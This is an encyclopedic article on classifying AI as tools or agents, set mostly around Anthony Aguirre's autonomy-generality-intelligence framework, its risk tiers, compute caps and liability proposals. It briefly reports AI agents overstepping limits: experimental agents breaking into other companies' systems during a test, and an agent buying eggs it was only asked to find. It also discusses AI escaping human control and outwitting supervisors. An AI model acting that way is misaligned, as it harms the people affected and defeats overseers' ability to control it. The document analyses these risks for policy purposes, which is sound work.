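# Tool AI and agentic AI: classifying AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence

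## Tools, agents and the words used to classify AI

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that people use as an instrument and keep under their control. Agentic AI takes actions toward a goal, with human supervision that ranges from approval of each step to none. The two overlap, and part of the debate over making advanced AI safe is where to draw the line between systems people can control and those they cannot. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, proposed drawing it by autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that systems strong in all three are too dangerous to build now, and that people can have almost everything they want from AI without them.

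### One request, three systems

Suppose a traveller asks an AI system to plan and book a week in Lisbon in May for under 1,500 euros. One system might search for flights and hotels and list options with prices. The traveller then chooses and pays on the airline's website. A second system fills in the booking forms itself but waits for the traveller to approve each purchase. A third takes the request, the budget and a credit card number, books everything without checking with the traveller again, and sends the tickets.

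All of these systems do the same planning, but they differ in who acts, and therefore in the consequences of a mistake. If the list contains a flight on the wrong day, the traveller can notice and ignore it, whereas the system with the credit card would already have bought the ticket. With step-by-step approval, the outcome depends on whether the traveller reads the screen before clicking.

Aguirre calls a system passive if it mainly supplies information and the user takes the actions. If the system itself acts, he follows common usage and calls it an agent, and the less outside input or oversight it has, the more autonomous it is. He treats this as a spectrum. For a system that makes purchases, many arrangements are possible between approval of every purchase and approval of none, such as requiring approval only for payments above 200 euros or allowing an hour to cancel. An oracle, which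 only answers questions, is at the passive end.

Writers use the word "tool" in at least two ways. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI" for systems that are not agents. His example, according to the forum LessWrong, was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car. Aguirre's examples of Tool AI, however, include agents that are competent but narrow and controllable. He counts them as tools because people can control them.

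Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "agent" and trace the disagreement back to the term's first use in computer science in the 1970s. Definitions differ, for example, on whether a booking system that waits for approval before each purchase is an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, which includes the booking system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that an agent plan, adapt and act "with little to no human oversight", which arguably excludes it. The European Commission notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition in the European Union, although the Union's existing rules for AI models and AI systems apply to agents.

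### How text becomes action

An AI model is the trained network itself. A language model, for example, takes in text and produces text, but cannot buy a plane ticket by itself. An AI system is a model together with the software around it, its tools and permissions, and the people who operate it. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, similarly describes models as essential components of AI systems that do not constitute systems on their own.

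The scaffold is the software that turns a model's text into action. It runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools such as a web browser. A tool in this sense is a function that a program can run, and is unrelated to Tool AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for both the tools and the code that connects them to the model.

In the Lisbon case, the loop works roughly as follows. The scaffold gives the model the traveller's request and a description of each available tool, such as one that searches for flights and another that submits a payment. The model responds with text in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as the flight search with a destination and a date. Engineers call this a tool call. An ordinary program recognises the format, runs the search, and adds the results to the text that the model receives next. The model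 then produces another tool call, perhaps for a hotel near the cheaper airport connection, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs a final answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a loop of this kind as the test for whether a system is an agent. By that test, chess engines and self-driving cars are also agents, though much narrower ones.

The loop can also include a step where the program holds the model's call to the payment tool until the traveller clicks to approve it. If a developer deletes that check, the same model books the trip alone. If the developer removes the payment and booking tools instead, the model can only list options. The three travel systems could therefore contain identical models, and nobody could tell which system a model belonged to by inspecting the model alone.

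A useful agent needs a reliable model as well as a scaffold, because a long task has more chances to go wrong. Aguirre gives the example of a task with 20 steps, all of which have to go right. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about half the time (0.97 to the power of 20 is about 0.54). At 99.5% per step, the figure rises to about 90%. A mediocre model with a payment tool is still an agent, but few people would trust it to buy things unsupervised. In early 2025, Aguirre thought that general-purpose systems still behaved like tools partly because their makers had designed them that way, but mainly because they were not yet competent enough for people to trust them with complex actions.

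### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In Aguirre's scheme, autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. A travel assistant becomes more autonomous if it acts without waiting for approval. It becomes more general if it can also do other tasks, such as drafting a lease or explaining a blood test, including ones it wasn't trained for. It becomes more intelligent if it finds a better itinerary than a good travel agent would.

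A system can be high in autonomy, generality or intelligence and low in the other two. A bot that bids in online auctions is autonomous because it can place bids without its owner's involvement, but it does nothing else, and its method may be as simple as topping the last offer until it reaches a limit. A small language model is general. It can attempt a poem, a recipe or a tax question, but not at an expert's level, and it takes no action on the results. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is highly competent at predicting the shapes of proteins, which is very hard for people, but it does only that task, and only when a scientist supplies the input. Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-4, so high competence at a valuable task does not always require an enormous general model.

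These examples are easy to classify because each system is near an extreme on each property. They show that the properties can occur separately in simple or specialised systems, but not whether they still do in very capable general ones. The answer also depends on how intelligence is defined. AlphaFold qualifies as intelligent if the definition requires only "competence at cognitive tasks". Elsewhere in the same essay, Aguirre describes intelligence more broadly, as the ability to plan and carry out activities that bring about a desired future. A system that is intelligent in this sense already has much of what it needs to act autonomously, so the two properties look harder to separate.

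European law already uses versions of two of these properties, autonomy for AI systems and generality for AI models. The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its design to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat as a separate element of the definition. The Act describes general-purpose AI models as having generality and being able to perform a wide range of tasks competently. This split makes some sense because the range of tasks a system can handle depends heavily on its model, while its freedom to act also depends on its scaffold and permissions.

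### Granted autonomy and autonomous capability

A system's autonomy can mean granted autonomy, which is how much independent action a particular deployment allows, or autonomous capability, which is how much the system could do unsupervised if allowed. The travel system that only lists options has almost no granted autonomy, but the model inside it might be able to book the whole trip. The auction bot is allowed to act freely but has very little ability.

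Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy only in the granted sense, as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. They argue that this is a decision for the developer, separate from capability. To illustrate this, they imagine an agent asked to help a user understand the economic effect of generative AI in the United States since 2022. They keep the request, model, tools and computer the same and vary the user's role over five levels.

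At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and asks the agent for a summary or a line of code. A *collaborator* edits the agent's plan, divides the work with it and can take over its part at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback and can pause the agent, but cannot take over directly. The next level is the *approver*, and the highest is the *observer*, who only monitors. A capable agent that must consult its user before every action still ranks low on this scale.

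Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which in practice depends on the range of tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. Other researchers call the actions that a system's surroundings and permissions make available its affordances. These are distinct from both autonomy and agency. A travel system with no payment tool cannot buy a ticket, however capable its model and however little its user supervises it. The distinction between autonomy and agency is harder to apply in engineering than in theory. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which examines it for regulated settings, found no systematic account in the earlier literature of how to raise or lower an agent's autonomy or agency.

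Some evidence suggests that granted autonomy and autonomous capability diverge in real use. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, stopped to ask something or was interrupted by its user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because it rose smoothly rather than jumping with each new model release, Anthropic infers that the increase came partly from users letting existing models do more, and not only from growing capability. For comparison, Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

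Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that its comparison with METR's figure is loose. METR measures how long a task would take a human, while Anthropic measures how long the agent runs, and a fast agent can finish a long human task in minutes. The data also come from Anthropic's study of its own product.

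The same study suggests that users, as well as developers, decide how autonomously a system runs. Claude Code requires users to approve each action by default, but new users switch to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, so they are still monitoring it.

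Aguirre uses "autonomy" in both senses. In the body of his essay, a system is more autonomous when it acts with less oversight, which describes a deployment. When he sets thresholds for regulation, he also counts a system as strongly autonomous if somebody could easily make it act without oversight, which describes a capability. A company can reduce the autonomy of a deployment by changing a setting, and someone else can change it back. If autonomy is a capability, reducing it may require a different model, and a chatbot that has never taken an action might already count as highly autonomous.

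### The question in dispute

Aguirre argues that the danger of advanced AI lies in a combination of properties that builders could avoid. He concedes, however, that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that cannot easily be made autonomous. In a July 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also located the danger in systems that pursue goals of their own. Karnofsky had argued earlier, on different grounds, that agent-like general AI was dangerous but also unnecessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky was criticising, replied that tool AI ran into similar problems of specification and safety. Feng and colleagues take no side on extreme risk, but they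 claim that developers can set autonomy independently of capability. If that holds for the strongest systems, it would remove one obstacle to Aguirre's proposal.

The question has become more practical since March 2025, when Aguirre could describe most general-purpose AI as a fairly loyal assistant that seldom acted on its own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 highly agentic products already in wide use. In a later report on Claude Code, Anthropic finds that the tool's users average 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own experimental agents had broken into other companies' systems during what was supposed to be a controlled test.

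Legislators have begun to propose bans that would need to separate prohibited AI from permitted AI. Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for prohibition, reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill against superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced legislation in the United States. ControlAI's draft would prohibit superintelligent AI and let other AI development continue. Miotti uses "superintelligence" to mean swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. An AI travel agent that books flights would plainly be permitted. It is harder to classify a far more capable model whose operators, for now, only let it answer questions.

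## The autonomy, generality and intelligence framework

Aguirre wants rules that cover both the AI travel agent and the far more capable model that only answers questions. The March 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human* begins with a new interpretation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and ends by proposing legal duties that depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is.

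### Why not "human-level AI"?

Aguirre argues that there is no "human level" of intelligence, although AGI is often defined as AI that reaches it. People differ enormously in how well they do any given kind of mental work, and an AI system can be far ahead of people on some dimensions of intelligence and behind on others. In early 2025, AI systems did arithmetic much faster than any person but lagged at abstract reasoning. A system this uneven could outperform most people at most tasks for years before it caught up on the last few, so there would be no clear date on which it became AGI.

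Disputes over the term AGI have continued. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that AGI had more or less arrived with Claude Opus 4.5, at least by the standard OpenAI uses, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, was among those who disagreed. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) would drop the term. She thinks it stopped being useful in 2022, because ChatGPT was clearly general but below human level in most respects. Aguirre illustrates how loose the term had become with a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which, according to leaked documents, reportedly defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in profits for OpenAI.

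Aguirre keeps the term but splits general-purpose AI into grades. Human-competitive systems perform tasks at about the average human level, and expert-competitive systems do most tasks as well as experts. "Full" AGI does essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts, and can learn new skills and apply them in new fields. Superintelligence is anything beyond that. No single person would qualify as full AGI, which Aguirre compares to a large group of top experts. The grades still measure AI against human performance, so his own objection partly applies to them. He admits that the labels are reductive, but thinks they correspond to points where AI's effects on society change.

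Aguirre also reads the initials differently, as "autonomous general intelligence", written A-G-I, which makes independence of action part of the definition. The grades mostly leave autonomy out, so a system that only answered questions, but answered all of them better than the best experts, could arguably be full AGI without being autonomous at all. The *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human combines the two ideas, defining full A-G-I as high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above top human capability.

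### The three circles

Aguirre illustrates the definition with three overlapping circles, one for each property. They divide the page into eight regions, including the space outside all the circles. The region where all three overlap is the triple intersection. Aguirre claims that the most acute risks of AI come from this combination, because he thinks people could not keep control of systems that have it. He also thinks it explains why AGI is so attractive to companies, because the same combination makes people effective at work, and a machine that had it could replace them outright. In March 2025, he thought only humans were in the triple intersection.

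A Venn diagram of these properties needs thresholds because it places each system either inside or outside a circle, while autonomy, as Aguirre says, comes in degrees. The diagram also has a region for every combination, including very general and intelligent systems with little autonomy, although engineers may not be able to build a system for every region. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that the properties tend to rise together.

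It is also debatable which abilities belong in which circle. Aguirre lists capabilities that AI systems still lacked in early 2025 and assigns each to a property. Memory, abstraction and an accurate model of the world go under intelligence. Flexible problem-solving and the ability to handle sight and sound go under generality. Planning, self-direction and self-awareness go under autonomy. But someone who plans badly is unlikely to be a good engineer or doctor, even if a colleague carries out the plans. A developer who wanted a system with expert skills but little autonomy would therefore need to keep much of its planning ability, which Aguirre counts as part of autonomy.

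### What counts as "strong"

An appendix to the essay contains a test for each property, with examples on both sides of the line.

A system has strong autonomy if it can, or "can easily be made to", perform many-step tasks or take complex actions that matter in the real world without significant human oversight. Aguirre's examples are self-driving vehicles, robots and financial trading bots. GPT-4 and image classifiers do not qualify.

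Strong generality requires a wide range of applications, success at tasks the model wasn't deliberately trained for, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strongly general, along with MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go, shogi and Atari video games without being given the rules. AlphaFold, self-driving vehicles and image generators do not meet his criteria.

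To count as having strong intelligence, a system has to match human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general model has to do so across a broad range of tasks. In Aguirre's view, AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 meet this test, but GPT-4 and Apple's voice assistant Siri do not. The test is easy for narrow systems to meet, since a chess program from the late 1990s would pass it.

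Without the words "can easily be made to", a developer could sell a very capable model with no tools attached, call it passive, and leave customers to connect the tools. Aguirre tries to prevent this in two other places. His liability rules treat a system as passive only if it would have very little ability to act even after modest modification. He also says regulators should assume that people will remove any removable guardrail from a widely available model.

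However, Aguirre gives no measure of "easily". It might mean an afternoon's work for one programmer or a month of further training that costs a million dollars. In a 2024 table of AI capabilities, he noted that wrappers, a simple form of scaffold, can turn language models into agents. Giving GPT-4 a scaffold was therefore easy, yet he lists it as a system without strong autonomy. This is probably because GPT-4 could attempt long tasks but failed too often to count as performing them. If so, the autonomy test is partly a test of competence, and a later model could become strongly autonomous just by making fewer mistakes, with the same scaffold and permissions.

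### Risk tiers

The number of properties in which a system is strong determines its risk tier. A separate limit on computation determines the top tier.

| Tier | Which systems | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use; may include a safety case that national authorities approve |
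| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | A safety case that puts the risk of major harm below an authorised level, plus independent safety audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get the national authority's approval for a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the limit on risk, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
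| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

In RT-1 and RT-2, any required safety case would need approval from the authorities of every country where people can use the model. The RT-2 audits would include red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, both with and without access to its internal workings.

The rule counts properties without weighing them, so it groups quite different systems together. A clumsy general-purpose robot and a brilliant system that only answers questions are both in RT-2 because each is strong in two properties. Aguirre accepts that the count can go wrong and gives the example of an expert system for virology, which should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. This kind of exception makes sense, but it depends on what the system knows, which none of the circles represents.

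Aguirre argues that people must not build AGI under present conditions, but RT-3 is not formally a ban. One reason is that RT-3 has a lower threshold than full AGI, requiring expert-level performance across a broad range of tasks rather than top-expert performance at nearly everything. The other is that a developer of full AGI would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm. Nobody currently knows how to do this for such a system, so the condition would work as a ban, if authorities enforced it, until someone found a way.

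A developer has to register an RT-2 model, or get a plan for an RT-3 model approved, before training it. The developer would therefore have to predict the model's tier before anyone can test it. This is difficult in practice because, by Aguirre's own account, general-purpose models often acquire abilities that their developers did not expect.

### Limits on computation

Compute caps avoid the need to judge autonomy or intelligence. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication by a chip. Aguirre proposes starting with caps of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP per second (FLOP/s) on inference, which means running a trained model.

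The training cap was higher than the compute used to train any model that existed when Aguirre wrote. GPT-4's training took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the cap. Aguirre estimates that about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips deliver 10^18 FLOP/s, so the inference cap corresponds to roughly 100,000 of them. Developers would have to report models that exceed 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP/s in inference.

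Aguirre defines the quantities broadly to make them hard to evade. Training compute includes data preparation and fine-tuning. It also includes the training of a larger model if a small model learned from the larger one's outputs. For inference, he counts every computation that could have changed an output, then divides the amount added since the previous output by the time between the two outputs. By this definition, agents that read each other's messages would probably count together, since each agent's computation can change what the others produce.

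Enforcement would rely on the chips. In Aguirre's plan, any large cluster needs a regularly renewed licence from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, and stops running if the governor doesn't renew it. He thinks this is feasible because very few companies make advanced AI chips.

The caps are mainly meant to stop runaway progress to superintelligence. Aguirre acknowledges that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent AGI. A cap would also become less effective over time. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general-purpose AI followed the same trend, after five years developers could match a 10^27 FLOP model using about 10^25 FLOP. An agency would have to keep lowering the cap or replace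 it with rules about capability or risk.

In the main text, Aguirre applies the caps to every AI model, but the RT-4 entry covers any model that "also" exceeds a cap, which might mean only models already in RT-3. On the broader reading, a weather model that needed 10^27 FLOP to train would be illegal even if it did nothing except forecast the weather.

### Strict liability and safe harbours

Aguirre wants governments to change liability law first because regulation is slow. The EU AI Act, for example, took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force.

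Under his proposal, the law would treat creating and operating a highly autonomous, general and capable system as abnormally dangerous, much as it treats transporting explosives. The companies that build or host such a system would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for the harm it causes even if nobody proves they were careless. Liability would also be joint and several, which means that all the companies responsible would be liable and would have to settle among themselves who pays what. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could order a company to stop a dangerous activity before any harm occurred. End users would be exempt.

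Aguirre hopes that companies would respond by not building AGI until they could make it safe. As an alternative, he offers them safe harbours, which would return a developer to ordinary liability, where a victim usually has to prove fault. These would cover weak systems, which perform below expert level at their intended tasks; narrow systems, which are designed for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks; passive systems, which can do very little without direct human involvement; and systems with a guarantee that they are safe, secure and controllable. For any of these, the developer would submit a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor.

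Another safe harbour depends only on compute. Developers qualify by credibly estimating that their training and inference compute is below a threshold, which Aguirre would set at least ten times lower than the caps. This could create a mismatch with the tiers. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train an agent that turns out to be strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The agent would belong in RT-3, but the company would escape strict liability. The mismatch would matter most in the early years, when Aguirre expects liability to be in force but not the tiers.

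### How the scheme changed

Aguirre first made his proposal in a 2023 essay and only later defined the danger by three properties. In the September 2024 revision, *Close the Gates*, he wanted to prevent "superhuman general-purpose AI", whether or not it was autonomous. A table in that revision listed agency as one of 15 capabilities that AI systems lacked. He thought limits based on capability or risk would be complex to define, so he proposed starting with limits on computation, which is easier to count.

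The example caps in that version were 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s for inference. By March 2025 Aguirre had raised the training cap by a factor of ten and the inference cap by a factor of 10,000. The larger increase for inference probably reflects the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. He estimates that they need hundreds or thousands of times more computation per second to keep pace with a person. The old inference cap was close to what GPT-4 needed to process text at human speed, so it would have been very restrictive for a model like o3.

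The change in definition also made the proposal more permissive towards some systems. In 2024 Aguirre opposed training any neural network that was better than nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks, which would have ruled out a superhuman oracle. In 2025 he counts "smart and general" passive oracles among the useful systems that developers should continue to build. This makes the proposal more acceptable to people who want the scientific benefits of advanced AI, but also much more dependent on whether such a system would stay passive.

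Aguirre does not seem to have revised the scheme since March 2025, as the executive summary on the essay's website still had the same wording in June 2026. The summary also carried a notice for his later essay *Control Inversion*, which warns in its subtitle that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it.

### Classifying real systems

The table below applies the tests to some well-known systems. An asterisk marks Aguirre's own ratings. The others follow from his definitions.

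| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak* | Strong* | RT-1 |
| GPT-4 | Weak* | Strong* | Weak* | RT-1 |
| MuZero | Unclear | Strong* | Strong* | RT-2 or RT-3 |
| Self-driving car | Strong* | Weak* | Depends on how well it drives | RT-1 or RT-2 |
| o3 without tools | Weak, unless adding tools is "easy" | Strong | Strong* | RT-2 or RT-3 |
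| o3 with tools | Strong | Strong | Strong* | RT-3 |
| Claude Code | Strong | Strong | Probably strong | Probably RT-3 |

AlphaFold is the easiest case because it is excellent at one task and takes no action. It is in RT-1, so its developer would have no duties before training but might need a safety case before release. GPT-4 is also in RT-1 if it is unreliable enough on long tasks to count as weakly autonomous.

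MuZero is hard to classify. It plays whole games without human help, and a game of Go has many steps. If that counts as strong autonomy, a program that plays board games is in the same tier as AGI. Aguirre presumably means to avoid this by requiring actions to be relevant to the real world, but his sentence doesn't make clear whether the requirement also applies to many-step tasks. His generality rating is also doubtful. MuZero's learning method works for many games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, so the network that plays Go cannot play chess. If regulators rated the trained network, as they would for GPT-4, MuZero would be narrow and might drop to RT-1.

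A self-driving car is autonomous and narrow, so its tier depends on whether it matches a human expert at driving. A car that drives worse than a good human driver is strong only in autonomy and belongs in RT-1. If the manufacturer improves it until it matches the best drivers, it moves up to RT-2 and needs registration and independent audits. Oddly, the tier rises as the car gets safer, although an authority could still impose strict conditions on the worse car because duties in RT-1 depend on risk and use. Liability would not change, because Aguirre says self-driving cars should remain under their existing rules without enhanced liability.

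The two entries for o3 show the proposal's most important ambiguity. The model scored 88% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts average 70%. Without tools, it can only produce text, so it looks like a capable, general and passive system in RT-2. With a browser and a code interpreter, it can carry out long research tasks, which puts it in RT-3. But if connecting these tools counts as easy, o3 was already strongly autonomous without them, and both versions belong in RT-3. On this stricter reading, a developer could not keep a capable general model out of RT-3 just by choosing a restrictive scaffold.

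Aguirre's wording does not settle whether to rate the model or the complete system. He applies the autonomy test to "the system" but writes the other tests partly in terms of "the model". It would be reasonable to rate the model for duties that apply before training, when no scaffold exists, and the complete system for duties that apply before deployment. o3 would then need a tier for each stage, which the scheme does not provide for.

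The inference cap also makes a model's legality depend on how fast it runs. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a reasoning test whose puzzles take a competent person perhaps 10 to 100 seconds. To solve them at human speed, o3 would have to run at about 10^20 FLOP/s, which is the cap, so a company that ran it slightly faster would be breaking the law.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a good test of how the rules would apply to products in use in 2026. It can work unattended for long stretches, and users can switch off step-by-step approval, so it counts as autonomous under any interpretation of the rules. It is harder to classify as narrow than its name suggests, because it runs on a general model that can also draft a contract or explain a diagnosis.

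The remaining criterion is intelligence. METR's estimate of how long a task Claude Opus 4.5 can complete suggests considerable skill at programming. But Aguirre doesn't specify how reliable a system has to be to match an expert, or how many fields make up a "broad range". If Claude Code qualifies, it is in RT-3, and Anthropic would have needed approval before it trained the model and a guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm before it released the product. If the model's training compute exceeded 10^27 FLOP, it would be illegal altogether.

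Aguirre claimed that only humans were in the triple intersection in March 2025, but his tests, read literally, also put o3 with tools there at about the same time. He may have set a higher standard for the diagram than for the tiers, or he may have thought that agents built on o3 were still too unreliable to count as autonomous. Either way, legislators who adopted the tests as written would be regulating existing products and would have to decide whether to withdraw those products or raise the thresholds.

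### Two meanings of Tool AI

Aguirre proposes Tool AI as the alternative to AGI and describes it in two ways. The first, in the *Engineering the future* chapter of Keep the Future Human, uses the diagram to define Tool AI as AI outside the triple intersection of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems strong in only one of these properties are the least worrying, while those strong in two are more useful but need much more careful management. He does not claim that tools are safe, and compares the difference between Tool AI and AGI to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger.

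Later in the chapter, Aguirre describes tools as systems under guaranteed human control, "even if quite general and powerful". People have to be closely involved in what the system does and make the key decisions themselves. To the extent that the system acts on its own, its developer has to guarantee limits on what it can do. He uses "guarantee" to mean a probability of failure and a reason to believe the number, as engineers provide in other safety-critical industries. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for much larger ones.

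Many systems are tools in both senses, but some are tools in only one. A trading bot that can lose large sums before anyone notices is narrow, so it is outside the triple intersection, but it is not under guaranteed control. A system strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, with proven limits on its actions, would be under guaranteed control but inside the triple intersection. Aguirre seems to require both conditions in his glossary, which describes Tool AI as a combination of narrow AI, human-competitive general-purpose AI and guaranteed control.

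Aguirre also proposes building powerful tools from many parts, including ordinary software, that work together in ways people can follow. No single part would be close to AGI, but the whole would be highly general and capable. Whether the system avoids the triple intersection depends on how much it can do without human involvement. He calls it a tool mainly because people could monitor and control it.

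Both meanings appear in his legal scheme. The safe harbours for weak, narrow and passive systems follow from the diagram, while the safe harbour for guaranteed systems and the possible licence in RT-3 depend on control. To show that a model is passive, a developer would have to show that nobody could easily turn it into an agent, whereas showing that an agent is under control would require an estimate of how often the controls fail. If very capable general models turn out to be easy to make autonomous, few of them will qualify as tools by the diagram. Developers would then have to rely on guarantees, which nobody can yet give for a large neural network.

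## The case that AI lacking one of the three properties can be controlled

Nobody can yet give guarantees for a large neural network, so the case for Tool AI rests mainly on what a system cannot do when it lacks autonomy, generality or intelligence. Aguirre uses a comparison with a chainsaw and a pet tiger to argue that such systems are not inherently unsafe, though he does not consider them inherently safe either.

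A chainsaw can kill a careless user or be used for murder, but it stops when the user lets go of the trigger, so manufacturers can fit a brake and employers can decide who handles it. These precautions work because the saw does nothing to get around them. A tiger, by contrast, may find a gap in a strong fence even if its owner follows every rule. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a developer may be able to turn a passive AI system into an agent by connecting it to tools, whereas nobody can turn a chainsaw into a tiger by changing a setting.

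Aguirre claims that AI systems outside the triple intersection can be extremely capable and still remain under human control, if engineers make them controllable "at a level commensurate with their capability". This has to mean more than that tools are controllable, which would be true by definition if "tool" just meant AI that people can control. He describes tool AI as "(probably, in principle) manageable", at least while it stays comparable in power to the best systems of March 2025. Developers have since released considerably more capable systems.

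### Passive, narrow and weak systems

The argument is most direct for systems that lack autonomy. In Clearer Thinking's *AI: Autonomous or controllable?* (2025), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Aguirre calls autonomy and control "almost antithetical", because control requires the human input that autonomy does without. A language model that only produces text leaves the user to decide what to do with the text. It also needs further instructions from the user, so it works at the user's speed. An autonomous system could run at 50 times human speed, or its operator could run 50 copies at once.

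Greenberg imagines giving a language model access to his email and bank account, telling it to make money, and going to sleep. By morning it might have done 20,000 things, far too many for him to check. If the model could only make suggestions, he would wake up to a list of them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a smaller real case in which a user asked the agent Operator to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen. The paper distinguishes between a user's ability to limit what an agent will do, to stop it partway, and to reverse its action afterwards. A system that can only report what it finds makes no purchase that the user would need to stop or reverse.

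This protection is weaker if people just do what the system advises. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, an earlier chapter of his essay, Aguirre describes a chief executive whose AI system repeatedly gives good advice, and asks when the human role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". A system that only gave advice could have this effect. The argument is therefore strongest where users can judge the answers for themselves, as a traveller can judge an itinerary.

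Narrow systems are easier to control because their scope is predictable. Nobody knows in advance what structure AlphaFold will predict for a new protein, but it will not send an email or move money. Its developers can concentrate on one kind of error and compare its predictions with laboratory measurements. Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that "you don't need Einstein to pick your recipes," and he would choose the system to fit the problem.

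However, some tasks are less narrow than they look. Aguirre points out that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road. A predictable type of output can also be dangerous. A program that only designs molecules could design a nerve agent while remaining under its user's full control. Aguirre treats such misuse as a separate problem and wants strict limits on which powerful models developers release to the public.

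A weak system may be free to act in many areas, but people can outmatch it. Aguirre thinks the chatbots of early 2025 were in a "sweet spot", smart enough to understand what people wanted but not smart enough to plan elaborate deceptions. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he allows that even autonomous general-purpose AI at human or expert level could be manageable, since institutions already more or less manage many very smart people who act for themselves.

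The comparison with people leaves out speed and numbers. A company could run 10,000 copies of an agent of average ability, which it cannot do with an employee. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that effective oversight is difficult when agents operate at superhuman speed and scale, and that kill switches and rollbacks might not work. A less intelligent system is less likely to outwit its supervisors, but many weak systems could still overwhelm them. Aguirre's cap on inference speed would reduce this risk.

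### Meaningful human control

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says that a system lacking one of the three properties also needs "meaningful human control", in which people make the key decisions and guarantees limit whatever the system does on its own. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight and note that control can operate in advance or in real time. Aguirre asks for both kinds of control, since the guarantees operate in advance and people make decisions in real time.

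It can be hard to tell which decisions are key. An AI travel agent that must ask before it pays may still make an important decision on its own when it discards 200 hotels and shows the traveller only four. The traveller has no way of knowing whether one of the 200 was better.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that human intervention works only if the people responsible have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. The paper treats control as a property of the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines, so putting a person in the decision chain does not establish it. That person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it. People also don't need to approve every action, because limited permissions and automatic monitoring can provide some of the control. This supports Aguirre's demand for guarantees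 more than his demand for human involvement.

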